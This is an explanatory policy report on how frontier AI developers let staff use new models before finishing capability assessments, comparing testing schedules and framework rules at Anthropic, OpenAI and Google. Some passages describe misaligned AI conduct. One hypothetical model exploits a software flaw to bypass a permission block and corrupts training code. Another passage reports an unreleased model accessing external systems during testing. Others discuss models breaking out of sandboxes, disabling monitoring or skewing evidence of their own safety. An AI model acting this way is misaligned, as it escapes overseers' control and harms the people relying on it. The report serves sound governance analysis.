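# Staff use of new frontier AI models before the developer has finished assessing their capabilities

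## From training to a formal risk decision: the stages and who has access

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use each new model internally before they offer it to the public. Engineers write code with it, other staff ask it questions, and automated systems use it around the clock. This is usually called internal deployment, which means making a model available to a developer's own staff and systems for work beyond testing the model itself. It often begins before the developer has finished assessing what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. The developer answers such questions in a capability determination, its formal decision on whether a model has reached a predefined level of dangerous ability.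 The pending period is the time from the model's first use by staff or internal tools until that decision, and it can last for weeks.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The levels come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first version of its policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025 and that nine of them used capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller risk analysis. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

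OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The development requirement is hard to apply on time, because a model may have a Critical ability for a while before anyone confirms it.

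Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is met when models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. No single test measures either condition. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. People therefore have to weigh several kinds of evidence, which is a large part of why a determination takes time.

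### The stages, in order

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. Post-training then makes the model usable. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Much of the training to refuse dangerous requests also happens during post-training, so a model can have a dangerous ability before it has learned to refuse requests to use it.

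During training, the developer saves snapshots (Google calls them checkpoints), which are versions of the model from particular points in its training. Staff can test these snapshots and also use them for work, so internal use can begin before training ends. To describe how far one model has moved beyond another, developers use effective compute, a measure of training scale that counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's policy, three times the computing power combined with algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

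The first tests are mostly sets of questions, programming problems or hacking exercises that software can score automatically. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a quick check of this kind on various checkpoints after a post-training run. Staff look at the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks, and may add light versions of the tests for specific dangers. Google compares the results of fuller tests, which it calls early warning evaluations, with an alert threshold set to go off when a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety buffer that has to cover whatever capability the model gains between tests. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

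Expert tests are slower. Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, or run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes one such trial of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Participants had to produce virology protocols. One group used a snapshot of the new model, a second used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and a third had no AI help. The snapshot was "helpful-only", meaning it complied with every request. Testers want such variants because a refusal gives little indication of how much a model knows, but these variants would also be the most useful to a malicious employee.

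The developer then writes up the evidence. A system card is a developer's published report on one model's capabilities, behaviour and safety tests. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on the overall risk from its models, as its framework has required since February 2026. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should do some of this writing earlier, so that they have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

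The developer then makes a formal decision, which can cover both whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report, which covers both questions. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The company needs approval from those two bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers' models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, makes a recommendation and company leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In both cases, the people who sign off work for the company that wants to use the model.

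A developer can also make a determination in two steps. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It ran further evaluations and on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, designated Astra its first model at that level.

Public release, if it happens, is the last stage, but internal deployment has no fixed place in the sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes internal deployment as a separate phase between research and external deployment, with its own safeguards. A company can begin this phase after a short check, such as the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, while longer tests continue.

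### Why internal use differs from public use

The standard account of the difference comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The paper describes three layers, which Apollo Research calls lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

The model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards than the public version. It may not yet refuse harmful requests, and it may have permissions that no customer could give it, such as permission to change the company's code or even the systems that oversee it. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so companies have some incentive to leave them off. Stix and colleagues called this part of their account speculative because companies disclosed so little. Anthropic has since acknowledged in its policy that its internal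 tools can be less restricted than its products.

Privileged access refers to who can use the model before outsiders can. These users might be the whole company, a few teams or only the leadership, and they can include other AI systems. Privileged application refers to what they use the model for, which ranges from light help with daily work, to handing over parts of a project, to treating the model as an independent worker. The most valuable use is AI research.

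*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) has much the same three dimensions and points to a resulting problem for oversight, because internal use generates no signals that governments or the public could detect. When a public chatbot misbehaves, customers complain and journalists write about it, but people outside the company may never learn of a fault in an internal tool.

### Four kinds of internal access

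"Staff use" covers very different arrangements. The narrowest is testing, in which a small group tries to find out what the model can do, preferably in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. Testing alone does not count as internal deployment, but ordinary staff chat does. In chat, employees type questions and read answers, and only people act on those answers. Agentic tools let a model take actions, such as running code or changing files, with little human input. Inside a developer, they may have access to private code and internal databases. In automated AI research, the model designs experiments, writes training code or grades other models, so its work goes into building its successors.

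Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and expects the cybersecurity determination on March 22. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in most of the software the company runs, but nobody knows this yet. Eight testers use it in a sandbox, where the main danger is that it escapes. Two thousand employees can use it in staff chat, where it cannot act on other systems, but any of them can ask it for a working attack, and one may have a grudge. An engineer leaves it to fix a bug overnight through an agentic tool, and when it lacks a permission it needs, it exploits one of the flaws to get around the block, though nobody intended harm. The research team has it edit the code that will train the next model. A bad change it makes to that code on March 10 is still in place on March 22, when the company learns what the model can do and restricts access.

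The pending period is three weeks in every case, but the cases differ in how many people could misuse the model, what the model can reach on its own, and whether cutting off access on the last day would undo any damage.

### The case against early use, and the case for it

Insider misuse is the most familiar danger. An employee or contractor could use an unreleased model for a cyberattack or a weapons project, perhaps with a helpful-only version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Stix and colleagues also mention the subtler possibility that an employee tampers with the training of future models so that they stay loyal to that employee.

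The model may also do harm without anyone asking it to if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to Anthropic's policy, AI companies are a likely place for this to matter first, because a model used heavily there could influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says that catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. The risk is also present when a testing group uses the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing in 2026.

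Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its safety training and run it beyond the developer's control. But the weights exist whether or not staff are using the model, so theft is a weaker argument against early use than it first appears. Delaney and colleagues think an outsider would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Early use adds to the risk mainly by giving more insiders, and the model itself, a chance to access the weights.

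The last danger is that a new model speeds up AI research, so that the next model arrives sooner and can speed up the work again. Stix and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop in which human researchers do less of the work and understand less of the result. The developer might then need, within months, safeguards it had planned for next year's abilities. A pending period of a few weeks could matter a good deal, because the acceleration starts when the model begins the research, even if the developer has not yet made its determination.

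Early use is still worth a lot to the developer. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies employ, and Stix and colleagues expected automating their work to be a main reason for keeping advanced models in-house. A company that holds back its best model while competitors use theirs may fall behind, but some of the risks of early use fall on people outside the company.

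Finding faults through internal use also benefits the public. Staff who rely on a model all day will run into behaviour that no test designer thought of, and it is better that they find it before millions of customers do. Software companies call this dogfooding. Stix and colleagues note the drawback that a developer who learns about its model this way learns from failures, which may happen on important systems. Finding faults is therefore a good reason to run a trial with limited permissions, but a much weaker reason to give an untested model unrestricted access to the codebase.

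Safety research also needs early access, because researchers must run a new model to study how it deceives or to build a monitor for it. OpenAI used an early prototype of Voice Engine, a speech model, for safety research well before making it public, and Stix and colleagues commend the company for this. When OpenAI moved Astra's workloads into more secure environments in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment work. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A developer that kept its newest model out of that work would have to rely on older ones.

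Delaney and colleagues say internal use should add little to the risk from AI systems already available to the public. A developer can argue that the model, or the insider using it, lacks the means, motive or opportunity to cause serious harm. The argument from means is weakest while the assessment is pending, because the unfinished tests are meant to establish what the model can do. Early automated results and experience with the previous model help somewhat. Motive is hard to measure in a model that may behave well because it is being tested. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on limiting opportunity, by restricting who can use the model and what it can access, and by monitoring it well enough to catch it if it goes wrong.

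## How often frameworks require testing during training, and how long a decision takes

A pending period is shorter if the developer starts testing early in training, and longer if the tests and the decision take a long time. The first safety frameworks determined when testing started by setting a fixed interval between tests, measured in effective compute, months or both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with a fixed interval and have since dropped it.

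### The first schedules

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs. It also promised to test them every three months, because a model can gain abilities after its main training through better tools or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples).

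Anthropic planned to infer effective compute from a model's performance because it cannot be measured directly. One possible measure was cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If a new training method lets a model predict text as well as an older design would with four times as much computing power, effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the company used no more computing power than last time.

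OpenAI chose a shorter interval, promising to evaluate all its frontier models, including "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company could continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, stayed below "critical", the top of a four-step scale. Enforcing that rule requires tests during training, since a test at the end would come too late to stop the training run.

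Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had the longest interval of the three. The lab aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The Korean internet company Naver adopted a similar rule, which METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks. Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

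### How much time the safety buffer allows

Thorough tests take time, and training usually continues while they run. Anthropic therefore aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, with the warning triggered when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

If the warning appears at 1 unit of effective compute and the threshold is at 6, the worst case is that the company tests a model just below 1 unit and sees no warning. The next round of testing starts after effective compute has risen fourfold, to about 4 units. The company then has to finish that round before training increases effective compute by another factor of 1.5, which would take the model across the threshold.

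How long that takes depends on the speed of progress. If, for illustration, effective compute grows fourfold in six months, growth by a factor of 1.5 takes 6 × ln 1.5 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.8 months. An assessment that takes a month would then finish about three weeks before the model reaches the threshold. If effective compute instead grows fourfold in three months, growth by a factor of 1.5 takes about 0.9 months, or 27 days. The same assessment would finish a few days late, with the model about 6% past the threshold in effective compute.

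The choice of interval also has a large effect. The table applies the sixfold buffer to all three early intervals. The buffer was Anthropic's, so the other two rows show only what it would have allowed at those intervals.

| Interval between tests | Growth left before the threshold | Time left if effective compute grows fourfold in six months | Time left if growth is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
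| Every doubling (OpenAI, 2023) | 3 times | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Every fourfold rise (Anthropic, 2023) | 1.5 times | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| Every sixfold rise (Google DeepMind, 2024) | None | None | None |

Anthropic's three-month rule gave it extra time when progress was slow. At the slower rate in the table, effective compute only doubles in three months, so the rule would trigger the next test at 2 units instead of 4. At the faster rate, the calendar and compute triggers fall on the same day, so the rule adds no protection when the company has the least time.

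These calculations also assume that dangerous abilities grow smoothly, so that a weak form of the ability shows up well before the full one. If a model is instead poor at finding serious software flaws at 1 unit and suddenly excellent at 2, the warning sign and the dangerous ability appear together. If only compute triggers the tests, and compute grows at the slower rate, the next round starts three months after the jump. The assessment takes another month, so the company has had a dangerous model for four months before it knows. A bigger buffer would not help, because there was no early sign to find at the last test.

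thezvi saw this as the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach of learning from one deployment to the next: it could fail in exactly the cases where something discontinuous happens. There is some evidence of large jumps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in hacking ability over earlier models. But that is a comparison with earlier models, and it doesn't show whether the ability appeared suddenly during training or built up steadily.

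If a model passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic planned to lock down access to the weights immediately and have senior leaders consider deleting them. The company also expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling, or a larger buffer.

### Why Anthropic relaxed its schedule

Anthropic's next major revision made the opposite change. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, meaning techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had no way to predict the buffer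 with confidence, so it used observations and rough predictions.

A three-day delay hardly matters, especially if the teams used the time to improve the tests, as Anthropic said they did. The admission about the buffer is more serious, because a developer can rely on the 1.8 months in the example above only if someone can establish that the warning comes at one-sixth of the threshold and not, say, at one-half. At one-half, the model would cross the threshold before the next fourfold test began. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but it added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

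The new version, 2.0, kept the fourfold trigger, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. The company thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, so it asked instead for informal estimates of how much a model's results would improve with further training and research.

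Both explanations are plausible, and a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a good one that comes a little late. But the fixed buffer made it safe to wait for a fourfold rise. Without it, readers can't work out from the policy how long an assessment can run before its results no longer apply to the model.

### From preliminary check to decision in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in effect from May 2025 until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, sets out each step from a new model to a determination of its capabilities.

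Anthropic's policy started with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky domains showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a full assessment.

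Staff compared each model with the last one they had fully assessed, so small increases added up. A model that represented a threefold rise would fall short of the standard and need no full assessment. If its successor represented another threefold rise, the successor would be at nine times the old baseline and would need one.

The full assessment had four parts:

- Staff had to identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
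- They had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score did not come from a badly designed test.
- They had to make a real effort to draw out the model's abilities, using versions without safety training and the kinds of tools a realistic attacker would have.
- They had to forecast informally whether further training or better techniques would change the results before the next round.

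For automated AI research, Anthropic considered both of its thresholds ruled out if a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This shortcut saves time only while models still fail the easier test.

The developer was "ideally" to finish the testing and make the decision within "about a month" of the model becoming notably more capable. This was a target rather than a deadline, and the month could start before or after staff began to use the model. It therefore set no fixed limit on how long staff could use the model before the assessment was finished.

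Staff then wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough from each threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In high-stakes cases the two executives were likely to ask for internal and outside feedback first, which could delay the decision. Before going ahead with deployment, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

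When a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could partly make up for the missing buffer by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. But this was optional, and it depended on knowing how close the model was to the threshold.

### What current frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, in effect since July 2026, sets no interval for tests during training. It sets a regular schedule for Risk Reports, but these cover the company's models as a group and do not follow the progress of a training run. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic still generally evaluates several snapshots from training and bases its final determination on the versions it might release and on trends during training. The company chooses how many snapshots to test and when.

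In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its doubling rule with a list, quoted by METR, of what its framework covers. The list includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even one for internal use only. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. When it announced this version, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A testing schedule tied to large training runs could miss such improvements, and OpenAI responded by building tests it could run more often.

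OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows testing during development without specifying when. It states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

By version 3.0, in 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had replaced testing at set intervals with testing triggered by events. In the passage METR quotes, the lab commits to assessing a new frontier model's risks for its first external deployment, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities. It looks for new capabilities with automated tests, which it may run, for example, when a pretraining or post-training run ends. Google's 2026 framework also ties its quick checks to post-training runs.

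METR reports that Microsoft runs a quick assessment during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months. Amazon says only that it tests on an ongoing basis, including during training. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, planned to wait until the end of a training run, then introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests only if the model scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. The European Union's code of practice also lets developers define their own trigger points.

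A model tested in the middle of training may do badly because it has not yet had the fine-tuning that makes its abilities usable. Anthropic recognised this in 2023, when it promised to fine-tune unfinished models before testing them. Tying tests to events, such as the end of a training stage, avoids some of this problem, but outsiders can no longer tell when a test is late. Anthropic could report a three-day delay in 2024 only because it had set itself a deadline.

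### Why decisions lag behind the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, gives typical durations for assessments in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Comparing a new model with an earlier one relies mostly on automated tests and takes days. This comparison is often enough if the new model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe, or only slightly better. A model closer to a threshold needs a check on whether it removes a specific obstacle to an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. This check takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the model, and longer if the results are surprising.

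The tests that take the most effort are full simulations, such as uplift trials in which novices try to work through the main steps of an attack using harmless substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum considers these so demanding that developers may do better to run them periodically than for every model. A decision can therefore come within days for a model that closely resembles its predecessor, but may take weeks for one that is a big jump and whose abilities are less familiar.

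Developers can shorten the wait by starting the slow tests before training ends, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score from each test. For the slower expert tests and uplift trials, it used a helpful-only version of one earlier snapshot, which it chose based on automated results and what staff knew about how the snapshots differed. It then compared automated scores and concluded that the earlier snapshot had about the same risk-relevant capabilities as the released model.

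That conclusion is only as reliable as the automated tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that Mythos Preview scores so close to the maximum on many of the company's most objective tests that they can no longer measure improvement. Two snapshots could both score near the top and still differ in how much they would help an expert. The company also found oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. Testing an earlier snapshot is a sensible compromise, but if the model improves afterwards, the human trials will understate its abilities.

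Saturated tests also make the decision harder. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on the trend in capabilities across models and on reports from internal users about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Staff can give such reports only after working with the model, so some internal use has to come before the decision on this threshold.

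A company can decide faster if it doesn't wait for a definite answer. OpenAI based its first, provisional judgement of Astra on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Time allowed to outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually have less time than the developer's own teams. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that the time allowed before release ranges from none or less than a week to more than 20 business days. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside groups had about a week. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

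According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests and find obvious problems. They usually cannot design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat tests that went wrong. Finding no dangerous ability after one week is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Giving outside evaluators more time requires the developer to assign staff to support them and may delay the release. Twenty business days is four weeks, which would take up nearly all of the month that Anthropic's version 2.2 aimed for. Evaluators can start on an earlier snapshot, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the snapshot is too different from the version the company deploys. Because these periods are counted back from public release, an outside group may receive a model only after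 the developer's own staff have begun to use it.

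## Whether framework texts allow staff use while the decision is pending

Most frameworks in force in December 2026 let staff use a new model before the developer has determined what it can do. This permission is rarely explicit, but the rules apply only after some event, such as a public release or a finding that the model is dangerous, and staff can start work before then. OpenAI comes closest to an exception, because it promises to test some internal systems before deploying them and to add safeguards early if it forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level.

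Four events can trigger a rule: public release, a finding that a model has reached a threshold, a forecast that it will reach one, and large-scale use inside the company. Suppose a model finishes training on day 1, staff begin using it on day 10 to write code and run experiments, and the developer determines on day 40 that it has reached a threshold. The event that triggers the developer's rule determines what the developer has to do on each of those days.

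### Public release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before the company offers outsiders a model with High biological or hacking abilities. This rule requires nothing on day 1 or day 10. On day 40 the company learns that it can't release the model until the safeguards are ready, but the rule doesn't change staff access.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. In the example, no analysis is due on any of the three days unless the company releases the model.

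A rule that applies only when a model is released doesn't cover one that the developer keeps to itself, so a framework needs some other trigger to cover such models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to offer it to anyone else. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

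### A finding by the company: Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026. In a newsletter article of November 12, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) still treated it as the policy in force.

Under version 3.4, a Risk Report must cover every model that Anthropic has released. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's potential risks from automated research or from misalignment in high-stakes settings (mainly AI companies) significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. Any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

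Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic determines on day 40 that the example model meets the test. A Risk Report published on day 39 can leave the model out, because Anthropic has not yet decided. A report published on day 41 has to include it, even if the coverage date is day 11, the earliest permitted, because staff were already using the model by day 11.

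The August 2026 report used the full allowance. It came out on August 14 and covered the company's models as of July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarked that a lag this long would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed quite long.

A separate rule covers the months between reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. The date of first use does not affect this deadline, and the rule never requires staff to stop using the model. In the example, the rule requires nothing until Anthropic makes its determination on day 40. The analysis is then due on day 70, when staff have already used the model for 60 days. If Anthropic did not reach its determination until day 100, the analysis would not be due until day 130.

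The standard for triggering the publication deadline is fairly low, since the company has to conclude only that the model "could pose" greater risks. Anthropic could conclude this from early tests, well before it decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it did so on day 10, the analysis would be due on day 40. But the policy sets no deadline for reaching the conclusion, so a company that assesses its model quickly must publish sooner than one that assesses it slowly.

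Judgements about whether a model has crossed a threshold can be very close. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of two named in its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

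Zinner reports that Anthropic also disclosed, in a November 2 amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. A deadline that starts when the company recognises a risk offers little protection if the company recognises it late.

Each Risk Report must also discuss any decision Anthropic has made since the previous report to deploy an in-scope model internally, if no report would otherwise review that decision. Anthropic must explain how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what has been learned since. For the example model, it would have to compare what it believed on day 10 with what it knew after day 40. This requirement gives the people who approve early use a reason to record their grounds. However, the review comes only after the use has happened, and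 it doesn't cover a model that Anthropic never judges to be in scope.

### What changed after version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February, already had a 30-day rule that ran from the company's own determination, but it covered more kinds of risk than version 3.4 does. It applied to internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models under any of the policy's thresholds, including the two for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 leaves those two out of the test for internal models. If staff began using a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, version 3.0 would have required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of the determination, while version 3.4 requires this only if the model also raises the risk from misalignment or automated research.

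A reasonable argument for the narrower test is that a few thousand employees are a much smaller group than the public. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards in May 2025, it argued that the danger from a model with basic weapons knowledge comes mostly from large numbers of people using it without safeguards. The argument is weaker for the more advanced biological threshold, where one skilled team could do enormous damage.

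The comparison group also changed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared an internal model with the models available to the public. Under version 3.4, it compares the model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, released or not. Suppose the company publishes an analysis of internal model A, and staff then move to internal model B, which carries similar risks. Version 3.0 required a separate discussion of B because B still exceeded anything on the market, but version 3.4 does not. This saves Anthropic from publishing nearly the same analysis twice, but people outside the company may not learn that B exists.

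Most of this rewording probably dates from version 3.3, in May 2026. Anthropic described that update in one line as refining its approach to "off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". It mentioned no similar change in its summaries of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4. Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date; before that, a report had to cover models as of its publication date.

A smaller difference concerns autonomous research. In version 3.0, the 30-day rule applied to any internal model that was in scope, which by definition included any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Version 3.4 keeps this definition for Risk Reports, but its 30-day rule repeats only the general test and doesn't automatically include these models. Anthropic may well intend to treat them as before. Read literally, however, the text now lets the company start using a model for such research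 on day 10 and wait until the next regular report to discuss it.

### High and Critical findings at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report deals with the risks. This includes planned releases, powerful internal agents, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

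OpenAI must run its automated tests on every covered model before deployment, which for a powerful internal agent means before day 10. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for slower, more detailed studies. The framework doesn't expressly require staff to wait for those studies, so they could be using the agent while experts are still deciding whether it has reached a threshold.

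The framework is less clear about a chat model that OpenAI plans to release later. It covers the model, but "before deployment" could mean before the public gets it or before staff do. If it means the public, employees may use the model on day 10 before any of the tests have been run. The wording supports either interpretation because OpenAI uses "deployment" for both internal and external use and only sometimes specifies which.

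If the determination on day 40 is High, the consequences for staff depend on the kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft, but does not require safeguards against misuse until release. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills that can also act on its own for long periods could break out of a sandbox or disable monitoring, and the company might then lose track of every other risk.

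For AI self-improvement, a High finding requires only security controls. A model reaches this level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Staff will want to use such a model as widely as possible, and the finding doesn't restrict their use of it.

If OpenAI makes a Critical finding for any of the three dangers, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It is less clear whether staff must also stop using the model. The relevant section of the framework is titled "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but its rules refer only to development. An engineer who uses the finished model to fix a bug in the company's website is arguably not developing the model.

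In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached that level before the update. On August 18, 2026, after its provisional judgement of Astra, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Many Astra workloads were on hold at the time, but some training and evaluation continued under the company's strictest security rules. OpenAI then made the firm finding under the April 2025 framework.

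The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. So even a firm finding about a model's capabilities doesn't fully determine what staff may do with it.

### A forecast that the model will reach a threshold

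A rule based on a forecast can apply before the tests are complete. OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level. If OpenAI forecasts on day 1 that the example model will be Critical, the model needs those safeguards on day 1 and still needs them on day 10. The finding on day 40 adds a duty to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If nobody makes the forecast, OpenAI has no duty under this rule until day 40.

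OpenAI has a weaker duty for models that look likely to cross any threshold, including High. It promises to start work on safeguards "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made". This is the most direct reference in its framework to the period before that decision. The promise doesn't require the safeguards to be ready before staff use the model.

OpenAI applied this idea to Astra, tightening its monitoring of the model after the provisional judgement without waiting for the firm finding. The company is also working on a framework to codify its proposal for safety documentation during training. That would add a check before day 1, but the check would apply to training. A model that passed it could go to staff on day 10 with its capabilities still undetermined.

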